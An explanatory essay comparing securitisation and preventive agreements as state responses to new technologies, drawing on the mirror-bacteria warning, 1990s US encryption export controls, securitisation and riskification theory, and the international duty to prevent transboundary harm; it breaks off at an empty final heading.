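# Securitisation and preventive agreements: two ways for states to handle risks from new technologies

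## What is the difference between securitising a risk and preventing it by agreement?

Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies measures outside normal politics, such as emergency powers, secrecy or action against an adversary. The term comes from a theory of security that scholars in Copenhagen developed in the 1990s. A preventive agreement is a treaty, or a decision taken under one, that binds all its parties to limit an activity before it causes serious harm. Governments have at different times used one approach, the other or a mixture to deal with fears about gene technology, atomic energy, weapons, schemes to cool the climate and artificial intelligence. The two are easiest to tell apart when nobody has built the technology yet and every option is still open, as is currently the case for a technology in biology.

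### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, which, like left and right hands, have the same parts in the same order but cannot be turned to match. Chemists call this handedness chirality. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones, and enzymes and immune receptors recognise these molecules by their shape. People can taste left-handed glucose, for instance, but their bodies cannot use it (*Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, The Straits Times).

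A mirror bacterium would be a bacterium with every one of these molecules reversed. Evolution cannot produce one because it proceeds in small steps and could not flip all of a cell's molecules at once, so a mirror bacterium would have to be made in a laboratory. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in the *Science* article *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should make one. Some of the 38 authors had long hoped to do so. Katarzyna Adamala, the lead author, had worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Most of the group were sceptical at first that the danger was serious.

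Adamala and colleagues reason that mirror versions of some common bacteria, such as *E. coli*, could live outside the laboratory. These bacteria grow well on nutrients that have no handedness, which are plentiful in many natural environments, including inside animals. Viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and most of the antibiotics that rival microbes produce might do nothing to them. Immune systems would also have trouble, since experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut up, which has to happen before the body makes antibodies. Ordinary bacteria get through the skin, gut and lungs of healthy animals all the time, and the immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria might stay and multiply. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

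All of this is inferred from chemistry and from experiments on separate molecules, since no one has a mirror bacterium to test. The authors concede that it would be worse than its natural relatives at using many nutrients. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), in the Russian-language outlet kz24.news, British scientific advisers also suggested that reversed molecules might hinder some of the ways in which bacteria infect ordinary cells. But the case for acting does not depend on the worst outcome, because a mirror bacterium that could infect only some hosts and settle only some ecosystems would still, on the authors' account, do irreversible harm.

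They do not trust containment either. Biologists can make a bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature, so that it starves if it escapes, but mutation or human error can defeat that safeguard. Adding more such dependencies lowers the chance of escape without eliminating it. More seriously, someone who has a contained mirror bacterium could remove the safeguards with comparatively little effort, and others could copy the method. Antibiotics against it might protect some people and crops, but nobody could spread them through every forest and ocean. A rule would therefore have to stop people from making mirror bacteria, because one that governed only their handling would come too late.

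### Two ways for a government to respond

Suppose a government reads this warning and first asks who might build and use such an organism. Its defence ministry classifies the research. Its intelligence agencies watch a rival's biology laboratories, and officials cut off that country's supply of mirror-image DNA and bar its scientists from joint projects. The government cites the danger to justify setting aside rules that normally protect open science and trade. Then someone argues that the country needs its own mirror bacterium, to test drugs against it or to deter the rival. The rival cannot tell whether the programme is defensive or offensive, so it starts one too. Both governments are trying to protect their own people, but together they make it more likely that someone creates the organism.

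This sequence is invented, but Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) treat something like it as a real possibility in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the American research institute RAND. They say one reason someone might pursue mirror life is the belief that it could serve as a controllable weapon. They judge secrecy to be destabilising, and infeasible because the materials and skills are spread around the world. They also say that an approach confined to allies risks provoking the competition it is meant to prevent.

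In the other course, the government proposes that nobody, itself included, build mirror bacteria, and looks for a rule that its rivals could also accept. Adamala and colleagues sketched a possible rule, under which authorities would not permit research aimed at making a mirror bacterium and funders would not pay for it. Limits on two of the main components, a full mirror genome and a full set of mirror proteins, would block the work at an earlier stage. They also suggested monitoring who buys the chemical building blocks. Work on individual mirror molecules, which may yield longer-lasting medicines, would continue without new restrictions. Research on defences would be open and international, and would not involve making the organism.

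Kalra and colleagues go further, arguing that the United States should commit itself not to develop mirror life even if it suspects that others are doing so. This makes sense only if an American mirror bacterium would add to the danger without offering any protection, as the argument about containment and countermeasures implies. To a government that sees a hostile weapons programme, the commitment still sounds like unilateral disarmament. But their strategy keeps some tools of rivalry, including monitoring, verification and what they call early-stage deterrence, so a government could seek a common rule and still prepare for someone to break it.

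A state's willingness to agree not to build mirror bacteria depends on what it believes it is giving up. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy institute, contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts warned about them and which gave their owners a strategic advantage. Nobody has built mirror bacteria, and by most accounts they offer little benefit. If every government believes that, each has reason to hold back whatever the others do, and an agreement mainly reassures them. If one government thinks it could control the bacteria and profit from them, the others will also want inspections. Shared assessments of the risk could narrow such differences of belief. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to prioritise these assessments with other scientific powers, especially China, while it advances treaties and legislation.

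### What has happened up to late 2026

So far the response to mirror life has followed the second course, prevention by agreement, but has not gone far. The scientists published their analysis openly and addressed it to the whole world. They described a possible catastrophe but named no enemy, and they asked for ordinary instruments such as funding rules, purchase monitoring and laws. In its brief *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board calls for international guardrails well before anyone could create a mirror organism. kz24.news reported that specialists in synthetic biology, biosafety and regulation met at the National University of Singapore in September 2026 to discuss the subject.

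None of this amounts to a binding international rule. The strategy that Kalra and colleagues published in July 2026 listed treaties among the actions with long lead times that the United States should begin to advance. That same month, Ireland (2026) reported for BBC Science Focus, in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, that prevention was proving difficult even though experts largely agreed on the goal. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), also published by RAND, still described policy discussions as emerging and aimed to give officials the basic facts. Governments have also given up very little through restraint so far, because none of them could build a mirror bacterium if it tried. If a secret programme existed, it would not appear in the public record.

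### Emerging technology and the Collingridge dilemma

Mirror biology is an emerging technology, meaning that it is new, is developing quickly, and could have large effects that are mostly still in the future and hard to predict. The British academic David Collingridge described the difficulty of regulating such technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to control because few people depend on it and little money is tied up in it, but its effects are poorly understood. By the time its effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. When cars were new, for example, governments could have shaped their use almost at will, but few people foresaw the smog and the suburbs. By the time they understood these effects, people had rebuilt cities around the car.

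The usual answer to this dilemma is to regulate in steps, adjusting the rules as evidence comes in. Kalra and colleagues argue that this would give little protection against mirror life, because there are few reliable warning signs and the first successful experiment may also be the point at which control is lost. Collingridge described late control as difficult, but here it might be impossible. More is also known than usual at the early stage, because biologists understand a good deal about how handed molecules interact and can reason about a mirror bacterium before one exists. That gives governments grounds to act early, though they would still be acting on a prediction.

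States have some time before anyone can build a mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues estimate at least a decade, and Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues estimate ten to thirty years. Those estimates assume large investments and major technical advances, and the Carnegie Endowment warns that focus and funding could shorten the wait. Adamala told Scientific American that she could already list the steps to a mirror cell, none of which depends on a breakthrough that might never come.

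### Treaties, protocols, decisions and declarations

If states did want a common rule, they could put it in several kinds of document, which differ in what they oblige anyone to do. A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law, whatever its title, so a convention, a covenant and a pact can all be treaties. A protocol is usually a treaty that extends an earlier one or adds detail on a narrower subject. States join it separately, so a country can belong to the earlier treaty and stay out of the protocol.

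The Convention on Biological Diversity is a treaty on the protection of living nature with 196 parties. It has two protocols on genetic material, the Cartagena Protocol on the safety of modified organisms and the Nagoya Protocol on access to genetic resources. Its governing body is the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all member states every two years. Between meetings, subsidiary bodies prepare texts for it.

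Such a conference adopts decisions of the parties, which governments do not normally have to ratify, so they are much quicker to make than a new treaty. How far a decision binds governments depends on the powers that the treaty gives the conference and on the wording, since "decides" is stronger than "invites" or "encourages". Negotiators argue over these verbs, putting disputed words in square brackets and passing them up to the next meeting. In the summer of 2026, the convention's scientific advisers met in Nairobi and sent forward a draft on synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, that contained two opposite options, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026). One would have set up a group of experts to study the field, and the other declared it unnecessary to continue such a group. The same draft noted that the convention had no clear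 method for identifying new developments in the field and assessing their effects, which is the situation in Collingridge's early stage. The conference then met in Yerevan in October and adopted decisions on subjects including synthetic biology, according to Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway*. Since the convention already has the field on its agenda, it is one possible place for a rule on mirror organisms.

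A political declaration is a joint statement by governments that creates no legal obligation, even if ministers sign it with as much ceremony as a treaty. A government that ignores it breaks a political promise but does not violate international law. One example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI, which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed in 2024.

Signing a treaty does not normally bind a state to all of its terms either. Negotiators first adopt the treaty, which fixes its text. States then sign it to show that they intend to join. They formally consent to be bound by ratifying it, often after a vote in parliament. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets the general rules, a state that has signed subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. The treaty enters into force,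 and so begins to bind the states that have ratified it, usually once a set number have done so. The Convention on Biological Diversity went through these stages fairly quickly. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026*, negotiators adopted it on 22 May 1992, it opened for signature on 5 June, and it entered into force on 29 December 1993, ninety days after the thirtieth ratification. The United States signed it in 1993 but has never ratified it. A decision on mirror life by the convention's parties would therefore not bind the United States, one of the two countries that Kalra and colleagues consider most important.

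### What coordination between states means

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that there is little agreement among writers on international politics about what coordination means, and they offer a workable definition. They use cooperation as the broader term for both coordination and collaboration. States coordinate when they acknowledge a shared view, or agree on a common goal and pursue it separately and in parallel. They collaborate when they do the work together, as when two governments' institutes test a system jointly.

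A ban on mirror bacteria would be coordination in this sense. Each government would police its own laboratories and suppliers, without needing to share laboratories or secrets with rivals. Governments can coordinate through a treaty, a declaration or an informal understanding, though legal force changes how much each can count on the others. Rivals can coordinate too. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, because both sides stood to lose from an accident.

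Securitising a risk means treating it as a threat so grave that a government may set aside ordinary rules to defeat it, often by acting against whoever seems to pose it. States can instead prevent a risk by agreeing in advance on a rule that limits the dangerous activity itself and binds every party, including the state that proposed it.

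## How does an issue become a matter of security?

The hypothetical government that classified research on mirror bacteria and cut off a rival's supplies could do so only because its officials called the organism a danger to the nation and enough people agreed. In the 1990s the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver tried to explain how governments get that kind of permission. He worked at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute with the British scholar Barry Buzan and others, and scholars elsewhere called their group the Copenhagen School.

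When Wæver published *Securitization and Desecuritization* in 1995, many writers wanted governments to treat poverty, pollution and migration as security problems alongside hostile armies. He objected that these writers kept two old assumptions, that threats exist before anyone talks about them and that more security is always better. He doubted both, and asked instead what a government does when it calls something a security matter.

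### Saying that something is a threat

Wæver's answer draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people sometimes act by speaking. Someone who names a ship or makes a promise creates the name or the promise by saying the words, rather than describing something. Philosophers call such an utterance a speech act. Wæver argued that a minister who calls an issue a matter of security also acts by speaking, because the minister moves the issue into a special category and claims the right to use whatever means will block the danger.

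Wæver traced the state's claimed right to use extraordinary measures to the logic of war. A state that loses a war may stop existing as an independent state, and then its debates about taxes or schools no longer matter. Rulers therefore put the war first and commit everything they have to it. The same reasoning can extend to any development that might destroy a state's political order, even without military force. It also led Wæver to an unusual definition, in which people are secure when they face a grave threat and have some response to it, and insecure when they face one without a response. People who face no such threat are neither secure nor insecure, and they can be better off than people who have security.

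Buzan, Wæver and the Dutch scholar Jaap de Wilde turned this argument into a research method in *Security* (1998). They place public issues on a scale. Non-politicised issues, at one end, are those the state does not deal with and people do not debate in public. Politicised issues, in the middle, belong to ordinary policy, in which officials draft rules, parliaments vote on spending and opponents object. Securitised issues, at the other end, are those on which the government can take extraordinary measures, meaning ones that break or suspend the normal rules. Issues can move in both directions, and their place on the scale can differ between countries. For example, some states leave religion to private life, others regulate it, and others treat religious dissent as a danger to their survival.

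An issue's place on the scale need not match the harm it does. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, compares terrorism with road accidents, which kill many more people every year. Governments mostly accept road accidents as a fact of life, but since September 2001 they have cited terrorism to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and several wars.

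### Who takes part, and what helps a claim succeed

A president who declares the nation in danger is a securitising actor. The nation is the referent object, the thing that supposedly faces destruction and has a legitimate claim to survive. Securitising actors are usually people with authority, such as ministers or party leaders, because audiences are more likely to believe them. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also identify functional actors, who strongly influence decisions about an issue without being the referent object or calling for its protection. For example, a company that pollutes a river influences decisions about the river, but its owners do not want the pollution treated as a threat.

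Many things can serve as a referent object, but in practice states and nations work best. Rivalry with other nations gives a nation's members a sense of belonging together, whereas humanity has no outside enemy to unite against. Buzan and Wæver later used the word macrosecuritisation for attempts to securitise issues on that larger scale.

The audience is whoever the actor has to convince, whether the public, a parliament or a small circle of generals. A politician who warns that the country faces ruin has made a securitising move, but the move succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it, and many such moves fail. To succeed, the claim only has to win enough support that the government could use emergency powers and people would regard this as legitimate, even if it never uses them.

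According to Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, an audience is more likely to accept that an issue is a security threat if the speaker describes a growing danger, an approaching point of no return and a way out. The speaker also needs standing with the audience, which a defence minister has on invasion and a fisheries official does not. It also helps if the danger involves things people already fear, such as tanks on a border or poisoned water. The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria had standing and described a point of no return, but few people had heard of the organism, so the scientists had no existing fear to draw on.

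Securitisation theory sorts threats into five sectors. In the military sector, the referent object (the thing said to be threatened) is usually the state and its territory. In the political sector it is the state's sovereignty or system of government, and in the economic sector its economy or an important industry. In the societal sector it is a shared identity, such as that of a nation or a religious community, and in the environmental sector it can be anything from a local species to the planet's climate. One technology can raise fears in several sectors. Officials who fear mirror bacteria as a weapon would probably hand the problem to a defence ministry, while those who fear for soils and forests would look to an environment ministry.

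### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver summed up his preference as "less security, more politics!" He was thinking of how rulers in Cold War Europe used the word "security". Communist governments linked public order to the survival of their system, so they could treat social unrest, or even ordinary contact with the West, as an attack on the state. Wæver compared pressing them for fundamental change to playing against an opponent who could change the rules at any time. Because elites decide for themselves what to call a threat, they can easily use the label to protect their own position.

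Wæver saw a way out in the West German policy of détente, the easing of relations with the communist states. Willy Brandt, who led West Germany from 1969 to 1974, spoke of stabilising the status quo in order to overcome it. If the eastern governments had less to fear from the West, they would have fewer excuses for repression and might treat more contact as ordinary business. Wæver calls this negotiated desecuritisation, since both sides were bargaining over which issues a regime could treat as emergencies. The regimes' end came more abruptly. In earlier crises a new leader had called for order and the party elite had rallied round him, but in 1989 nobody at the top wanted to make the call. Wæver interprets this as a failed speech act. He admits that it surprised him, and credits détente only with softening the regimes beforehand.

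He was just as wary of "environmental security", a phrase that activists and some ministers were promoting to get governments to act. Pollution is mostly unintended, whereas security policy developed to deal with opponents who mean harm. People who think in terms of threats tend to look abroad for the cause and overlook their own country's contribution. They also tend to expect the state to respond centrally, when the remedy may lie in the daily decisions of producers and consumers. Buzan likewise thought it might be better to make businesses include environmental costs in their accounts than to give the state emergency powers.

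*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) states the preference for desecuritisation more carefully than earlier work did. It regards security in general as a failure to deal with an issue through normal politics, and desecuritisation as the better aim in the long run. But it accepts that someone may reasonably choose to securitise in a particular situation. It treats securitising as a choice for which the speaker is responsible, not simply a report of the facts.

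### Encryption in the United States

Americans spent much of the 1990s arguing over whether encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, was a security matter. For decades after the Second World War, strong encryption was mainly a tool of armies, diplomats and spies. The United States government put it on the Munitions List alongside tanks and missiles, and anyone who wanted to sell it abroad needed a licence from the State Department. Few people outside government had any use for it, so few objected. In the theory's terms, encryption was already securitised, although nobody had put the question to the public.

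The spread of personal computers and the internet changed that. Software companies wanted to sell the same product everywhere, but they could easily get export permission only for versions with keys of about 40 bits, which were weak enough to break. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program that gave ordinary people very strong encryption. Copies soon turned up abroad, and federal investigators spent about three years looking into whether he had illegally exported a munition. They dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

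Officials now had to defend their position to a much wider audience. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Government agencies would hold copies of the keys so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. The encryption method would stay secret. The White House said that terrorists and drug dealers could otherwise use encryption to hide. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told a Senate committee in 1997 that uncrackable encryption would let drug lords, spies and terrorists communicate with impunity. The securitising actors were the White House, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Their main referent object was public safety. Software firms were the most important functional actors, because their decisions about what to build affected what officials could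 control.

The officials had authority, named villains whom people already feared, and could point to a moment after which nobody would be able to withdraw strong encryption, but most of their audience was unconvinced. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that users could defeat the feature that gave investigators access, and hardly anyone bought the chip. Companies argued that foreign customers would buy from foreign suppliers. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended that the government gradually relax the export controls. Most of the committee's members had received security clearances, and they concluded that the country could reasonably debate encryption policy without classified information. That removed one of the officials' strongest arguments, that the public would agree if it knew what they knew.

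Judges disagreed about the export controls on encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, sued the government in 1995 because he wanted to publish an encryption program without first obtaining a licence. A federal judge decided in 1996 that the program's source code was speech protected by the constitution, and later that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. Also in 1996, a judge in Washington dismissed a challenge from the engineer Phil Karn, whom the State Department had allowed to export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code.

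In November 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department, which regulates exports of ordinary goods with possible military uses, but he still described them as a security matter. His order stated that encryption exports could harm national security even if similar products were sold abroad, and that neither the public nor the courts could examine the evidence about those foreign products without risk to classified information. It also gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, a say in export decisions. For a while companies could export somewhat stronger products only if they promised to build in a way for investigators to recover the keys.

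The FBI then asked Congress for similar access to encryption sold inside the United States. The House intelligence committee supported a bill requiring this access in September 1997, but the commerce committee rejected a similar proposal, and no such bill became law. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The administration loosened the rules that September and largely gave in a year later. From January 2000 companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review.

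Encryption had mostly moved from emergency treatment to ordinary trade regulation, though exporters still had to submit products for review and could not sell to countries under American embargo. The theory describes this sequence well but does not establish its cause. Lost sales, lawsuits, foreign competition and cheaper code-breaking all added pressure to relax the controls. Some officials may have accepted the change because the controls had stopped working, without changing their minds about the danger.

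### The problem of the audience

The audience is also hard to identify. The export controls had been in force for decades before most people heard of them. Much of the public disliked the Clipper chip, while the House intelligence committee accepted the FBI's argument. Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that a securitising move depends much more on its audience, its context and the speaker's power than the idea of a speech act suggests. In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) describe the audience as one of the least developed concepts in the original theory and report that Wæver himself has agreed it needs a better definition.

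Part of the trouble is that the two founding texts differ. In the 1995 essay, Wæver wrote that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be so, but in the 1998 book the audience also has to be convinced. *WMD WMD WMD securitisation through ritualised incantation of ambiguous phrases* expresses this as Austin's distinction between illocutionary and perlocutionary acts. A speaker performs an illocutionary act in saying something, such as naming a ship, and the ship has its name even if the crowd dislikes it. A perlocutionary act is an effect that the speaker produces by saying something, such as persuading a crowd, so it depends on how the audience responds.

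Later scholars have tried to improve the concept of the audience by dividing it into types. Mark Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific audiences, each with its own expectations. Paul Roe separates moral support from formal support. For example, Tony Blair, the British prime minister, took his country to war in Iraq in 2003 with formal support from parliament but without moral support from the public. Balzacq and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look for the "enabling audience", which gives the actor the power to proceed. This helps explain the case of encryption, where the president could control exports without persuading the public, but the FBI needed a law to get access to encryption inside the country, and Congress did not pass one.

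The division leaves unclear how to tell whether an audience has accepted a claim. One proposal is to treat a policy change as the sign, but policies change gradually, as the American rules did in 1996, 1998 and 2000. In *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, McDonald objects more broadly that the theory concentrates on what powerful people say at one moment and neglects the surrounding context. Lene Hansen, who works within the Copenhagen tradition, pointed out in 2000 that some people cannot speak out at all. A woman who fears an honour killing may increase the danger by asking for protection, so a researcher who looks only for public declarations will miss the threat to her.

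### Security without an emergency

Unlike the Copenhagen School, the French scholar Didier Bigo thinks that issues become matters of security mostly through the everyday work of police, border guards, intelligence analysts and the companies that supply them. These professionals compile databases, draw up profiles of suspicious travellers and compete for budgets by ranking dangers. His best-known example is migration into Europe, where officials came to handle migrants, criminals and terrorists with the same tools and so encouraged people to think of them together. No leader had to make a dramatic speech or suspend a rule for this to happen. Scholars often group Bigo and like-minded researchers, such as Jef Huysmans, as the Paris School. Croft, in *European non traditional security theory*, calls their approach insecuritisation theory and counts it among the most prominent in Europe.

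Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde partly anticipated this. They accept that when a threat persists, a state builds permanent institutions to deal with it and no longer has to argue the case each time. A Dutch official who wants money for dikes does not need to explain that the sea is dangerous. On this view, Bigo's professionals rely on a case that was won earlier. His supporters can answer that often nobody can find that earlier case. Encryption gives this answer some support, since it was on the Munitions List for years before any public argument.

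Even the ordinary rules that took over in 1996 rested on an emergency. The law behind the Commerce Department's export controls had lapsed in 1994, so Clinton kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency, which he renewed every year. In September 2013 The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica reported, from documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had kept working in secret to weaken or get round commercial encryption after the public argument ended. The Copenhagen account fits the open quarrel of the 1990s but leaves out much of what happened before and after.

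### Can it be right to securitise?

Rita Floyd, a political theorist in Britain, disputes the preference for desecuritisation. She argues that securitisation is sometimes morally right, and she uses just war theory to say when. In a 2011 article she proposed three conditions: there must be an objective existential threat, the referent object must be morally legitimate, and the response must be appropriate to the threat. A government that protects its people from a deadly epidemic could meet these conditions, but a dictatorship that protects itself from its people could not, because its survival has no moral claim. Her book *The Morality of Security* (2019) adds rules for how a government should conduct a securitisation and when it should end it. The Clipper chip would probably fail her test, because it is difficult to argue that criminals' use of encryption threatened the country's existence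 or justified keeping a copy of every user's key.

Floyd's first condition conflicts with the Copenhagen method, in which researchers study how people come to accept a threat and do not judge whether it is real. Wæver warned that an analyst who also aims to maximise security may become a "co-securitizer", someone who helps to build the case that an issue is a threat. The condition is also hard to apply because governments usually control the evidence. In 2003 the American and British governments said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and many people who believed them would have thought the condition was met.

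Refusing to judge also has a drawback. Critics of the Copenhagen School, such as Michael Albert, argue that climate change is serious enough to need exceptional measures, and a theory that can only describe such claims cannot help anyone decide whether they are right. But people can accept that a danger is real without securitising it. They can instead present it as a risk to govern over the long term, which Olaf Corry calls riskification.

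### The dispute over racism

The sharpest attack on the theory came from Howell and Richter-Montpetit (2020), who argued in *Is securitization theory racist?* that racist thought is part of its foundations. Their main target was the Copenhagen School's idea of normal politics. In their reading, the school imagines normal politics as civilised, reasoned dialogue of a European kind, and securitisation as a slide back into a disorder that it associates with Africa. They said this hides the violence that European states carried out through their normal politics, including colonial rule, and concluded that scholars should abandon the theory.

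In *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, Wæver and Buzan (2020) replied at length and called for the journal to retract the article. They objected that two of its three longest quotations came from a passage in which their book sets out an opponent's position before rejecting it. The third, which the article attributed to Wæver, was by the philosopher Marina Sbisà, and Wæver had used it only as an epigraph. They also said that they had cited writers such as Samuel Huntington as examples of securitisation, and that the article treated these writers as authorities they endorsed. They argued that a critic can make a text appear to mean anything by taking fragments out of context, and compared the method to a deepfake. They regarded the accusation as an attack on themselves as well as their theory.

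In Duck of Minerva's *It isn’t just about Wæver and Buzan* (2020), a scholar outside the dispute called the article's reading of the theory tendentious. Anyone can check the complaints about quotations against the printed texts, and if they are right, they seriously weaken the claim that racism lies at the theory's foundation. The question about normal politics would remain, because the police may treat some groups harshly under ordinary law, and a researcher who looks only for suspended rules will not notice. Returning an issue to ordinary politics is an improvement only for people whom ordinary politics treats fairly. Wæver and Buzan accept that scholars could develop the theory further to study racism, and they cite work that already uses it for that purpose.

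## What makes prevention a different approach?

A government can take a danger seriously without looking for an enemy. Corry (2012) described this alternative in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*. Several writers on security were then calling risk the new security, by which they meant that governments had begun to take exceptional measures against merely possible dangers and to make those measures permanent. Corry replied that these writers had merged two kinds of politics. He defined a threat as a direct cause of harm and a risk as a condition that makes harm possible. Presenting an issue as a risk starts a separate process, riskification, which has its own logic and dangers.

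Suppose fires keep breaking out in a town of wooden houses. If an arsonist is responsible, he is the direct cause, and the council can impose a curfew, send out patrols and arrest him. But the lanes are also too narrow for a fire engine, the houses stand wall to wall, and nobody has checked the wiring. These conditions explain why a single spark, whether from the arsonist or a frying pan, could burn down the whole town. Corry calls them constitutive causes of harm. The council can deal with them by changing the building rules. This takes decades, doesn't depend on finding a culprit, and applies to the councillors' own houses too.

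*Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* (Morsut and Engen, 2023) compares Corry's theory with the methods of professional risk managers. In Morsut and Engen's account, people who securitise an issue plan to defend something they value against an outsider they cannot govern. People who riskify it plan permanent changes to the thing they value, to make it less vulnerable and easier to govern. The council can defend the town from an arsonist without changing the town, but it has to rebuild much of it to reduce the risk of fire.

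Prevention also differs from securitisation in its timing. When a threat has an identifiable source and an expected period of harm, people can act urgently and then stop. A risk may come from several sources at an unknown date, and no single action removes it, so riskification tends to produce long programmes of prevention, preparation and adaptation.

Morsut and Engen point out that Corry does not identify who riskifies an issue. They assume that it is officials and experts with enough power to make precautionary measures legitimate. Someone who securitises an issue has to win over an audience, but an engineer who revises a flood map may face no audience beyond a few colleagues.

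### Threats, risks and normal politics

A government can also treat a danger as a matter of ordinary policy. Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, asked whether Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands had securitised their preparations for a changing climate, and if so whether they spoke of threats or of risks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the framework for a study of American statements about AI. Their version compares three ways of treating an issue:

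| | Threat-based securitisation | Risk-based securitisation | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people claim | Something will directly harm a valued object and may destroy it | Certain conditions could lead to harm to an object that people can govern | People can measure, adapt and change the object |
| What they plan to do | Defend the object against an external threat | Govern the object better and make it more resilient | Get the most benefit by weighing the object against other goods |
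| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action, in the name of survival | Precautionary measures, including safety margins | Trade-offs with other goods |

A country downstream of a neighbour's dam could treat floods as a threat, a risk or a matter of normal politics. In threat politics, its leaders claim that the neighbour will release the water as a weapon, which lets them mobilise the army. In risk politics, they worry that the river could rise for many reasons, so they can raise the dikes well above the highest flood on record and stop people from building on low ground. In normal politics, parliament weighs spending on dikes against spending on schools and hospitals, and may accept a flood every fifty years because preventing it would cost too much. Risk politics gives safety more weight than normal politics does, but it leaves the ordinary rules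 in place, unlike threat politics.

Scholars disagree about whether the middle column belongs under securitisation. Corry says it does not, because a government managing a risk does not claim exceptional powers to ensure survival. *Variations of riskification* (Barquet, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) describes riskification as a softer version of securitisation and places it on a scale between normal policymaking and the classical emergency. The scale makes mixed cases easier to describe, but it also suggests that emergency powers differ from normal policymaking only in degree. A building code and a curfew differ in kind, because a council writes the code through its normal procedure, while the curfew suspends rights that residents normally have.

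The boundary with normal politics is no clearer. Rhinard and colleagues found evidence of risk-oriented securitisation that passed as "business as usual". If officials present their work as routine, outsiders may struggle to tell whether they are treating the issue as a security matter.

A preventive agreement also differs from riskification, which is a way of presenting an issue. An agreement is a legal result that governments may reach from any column of the table. Rivals may sign one because they fear each other, and friendly neighbours may sign one to save money. Riskification suits such agreements because it directs attention to conditions that every state can help to change, but a state can also use risk language to justify acting alone.

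### The duty to prevent harm across borders

Prevention entered international law through disputes between neighbouring states. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, Canada, damaged farmland across the border in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal decided in 1941 that no state has the right to use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The farmers had already suffered the damage, and the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of it.

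Sixty years later, the International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts and clarifies international law, addressed harm that had not yet happened. Its 2001 articles on the prevention of transboundary harm concern lawful activities that could physically cause significant harm in another country. They cover activities with either a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. The articles could therefore apply to a laboratory that tried to make a mirror bacterium, even if its biologists thought an escape unlikely.

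Under the articles, a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or at least to minimise the risk. The activity needs the state's authorisation, and the state must assess the possible harm before granting it. If the assessment shows a risk to other countries, the state must notify them and wait up to six months for their reply before it decides. It must then consult them if they ask, but they have no veto. If the talks fail, the state may go ahead, provided it takes their interests into account.

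Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence, meaning that a state has to make a proper effort but does not have to guarantee the result. A government that licensed a chemical plant carefully and inspected it regularly would not break the duty merely because a pipe burst.

The articles never became a treaty, although the UN General Assembly commended them to governments in 2007. The basic duty to prevent significant harm has a firmer status. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, described it as customary law in a 2010 case between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river. Customary law binds states even if they have not signed a treaty. The court relied on the duty again in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change.

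A government that takes this duty seriously begins by examining its own factories and laboratories. But the articles let a state withhold information vital to its national security. It must still cooperate in good faith and share as much as it can. A defence ministry could use this exception to hide the activities that most worry neighbouring states.

The commission also completed separate articles on state responsibility in 2001, which include a rule for emergencies. A state can plead necessity for breaking an obligation only under strict conditions, including that it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The duty of prevention applies much earlier, when the harm may still be improbable. But it leaves each state to decide what to permit at home, so states would still have to agree on a common limit to stop anyone from building a mirror bacterium.

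### Precaution when the evidence is incomplete

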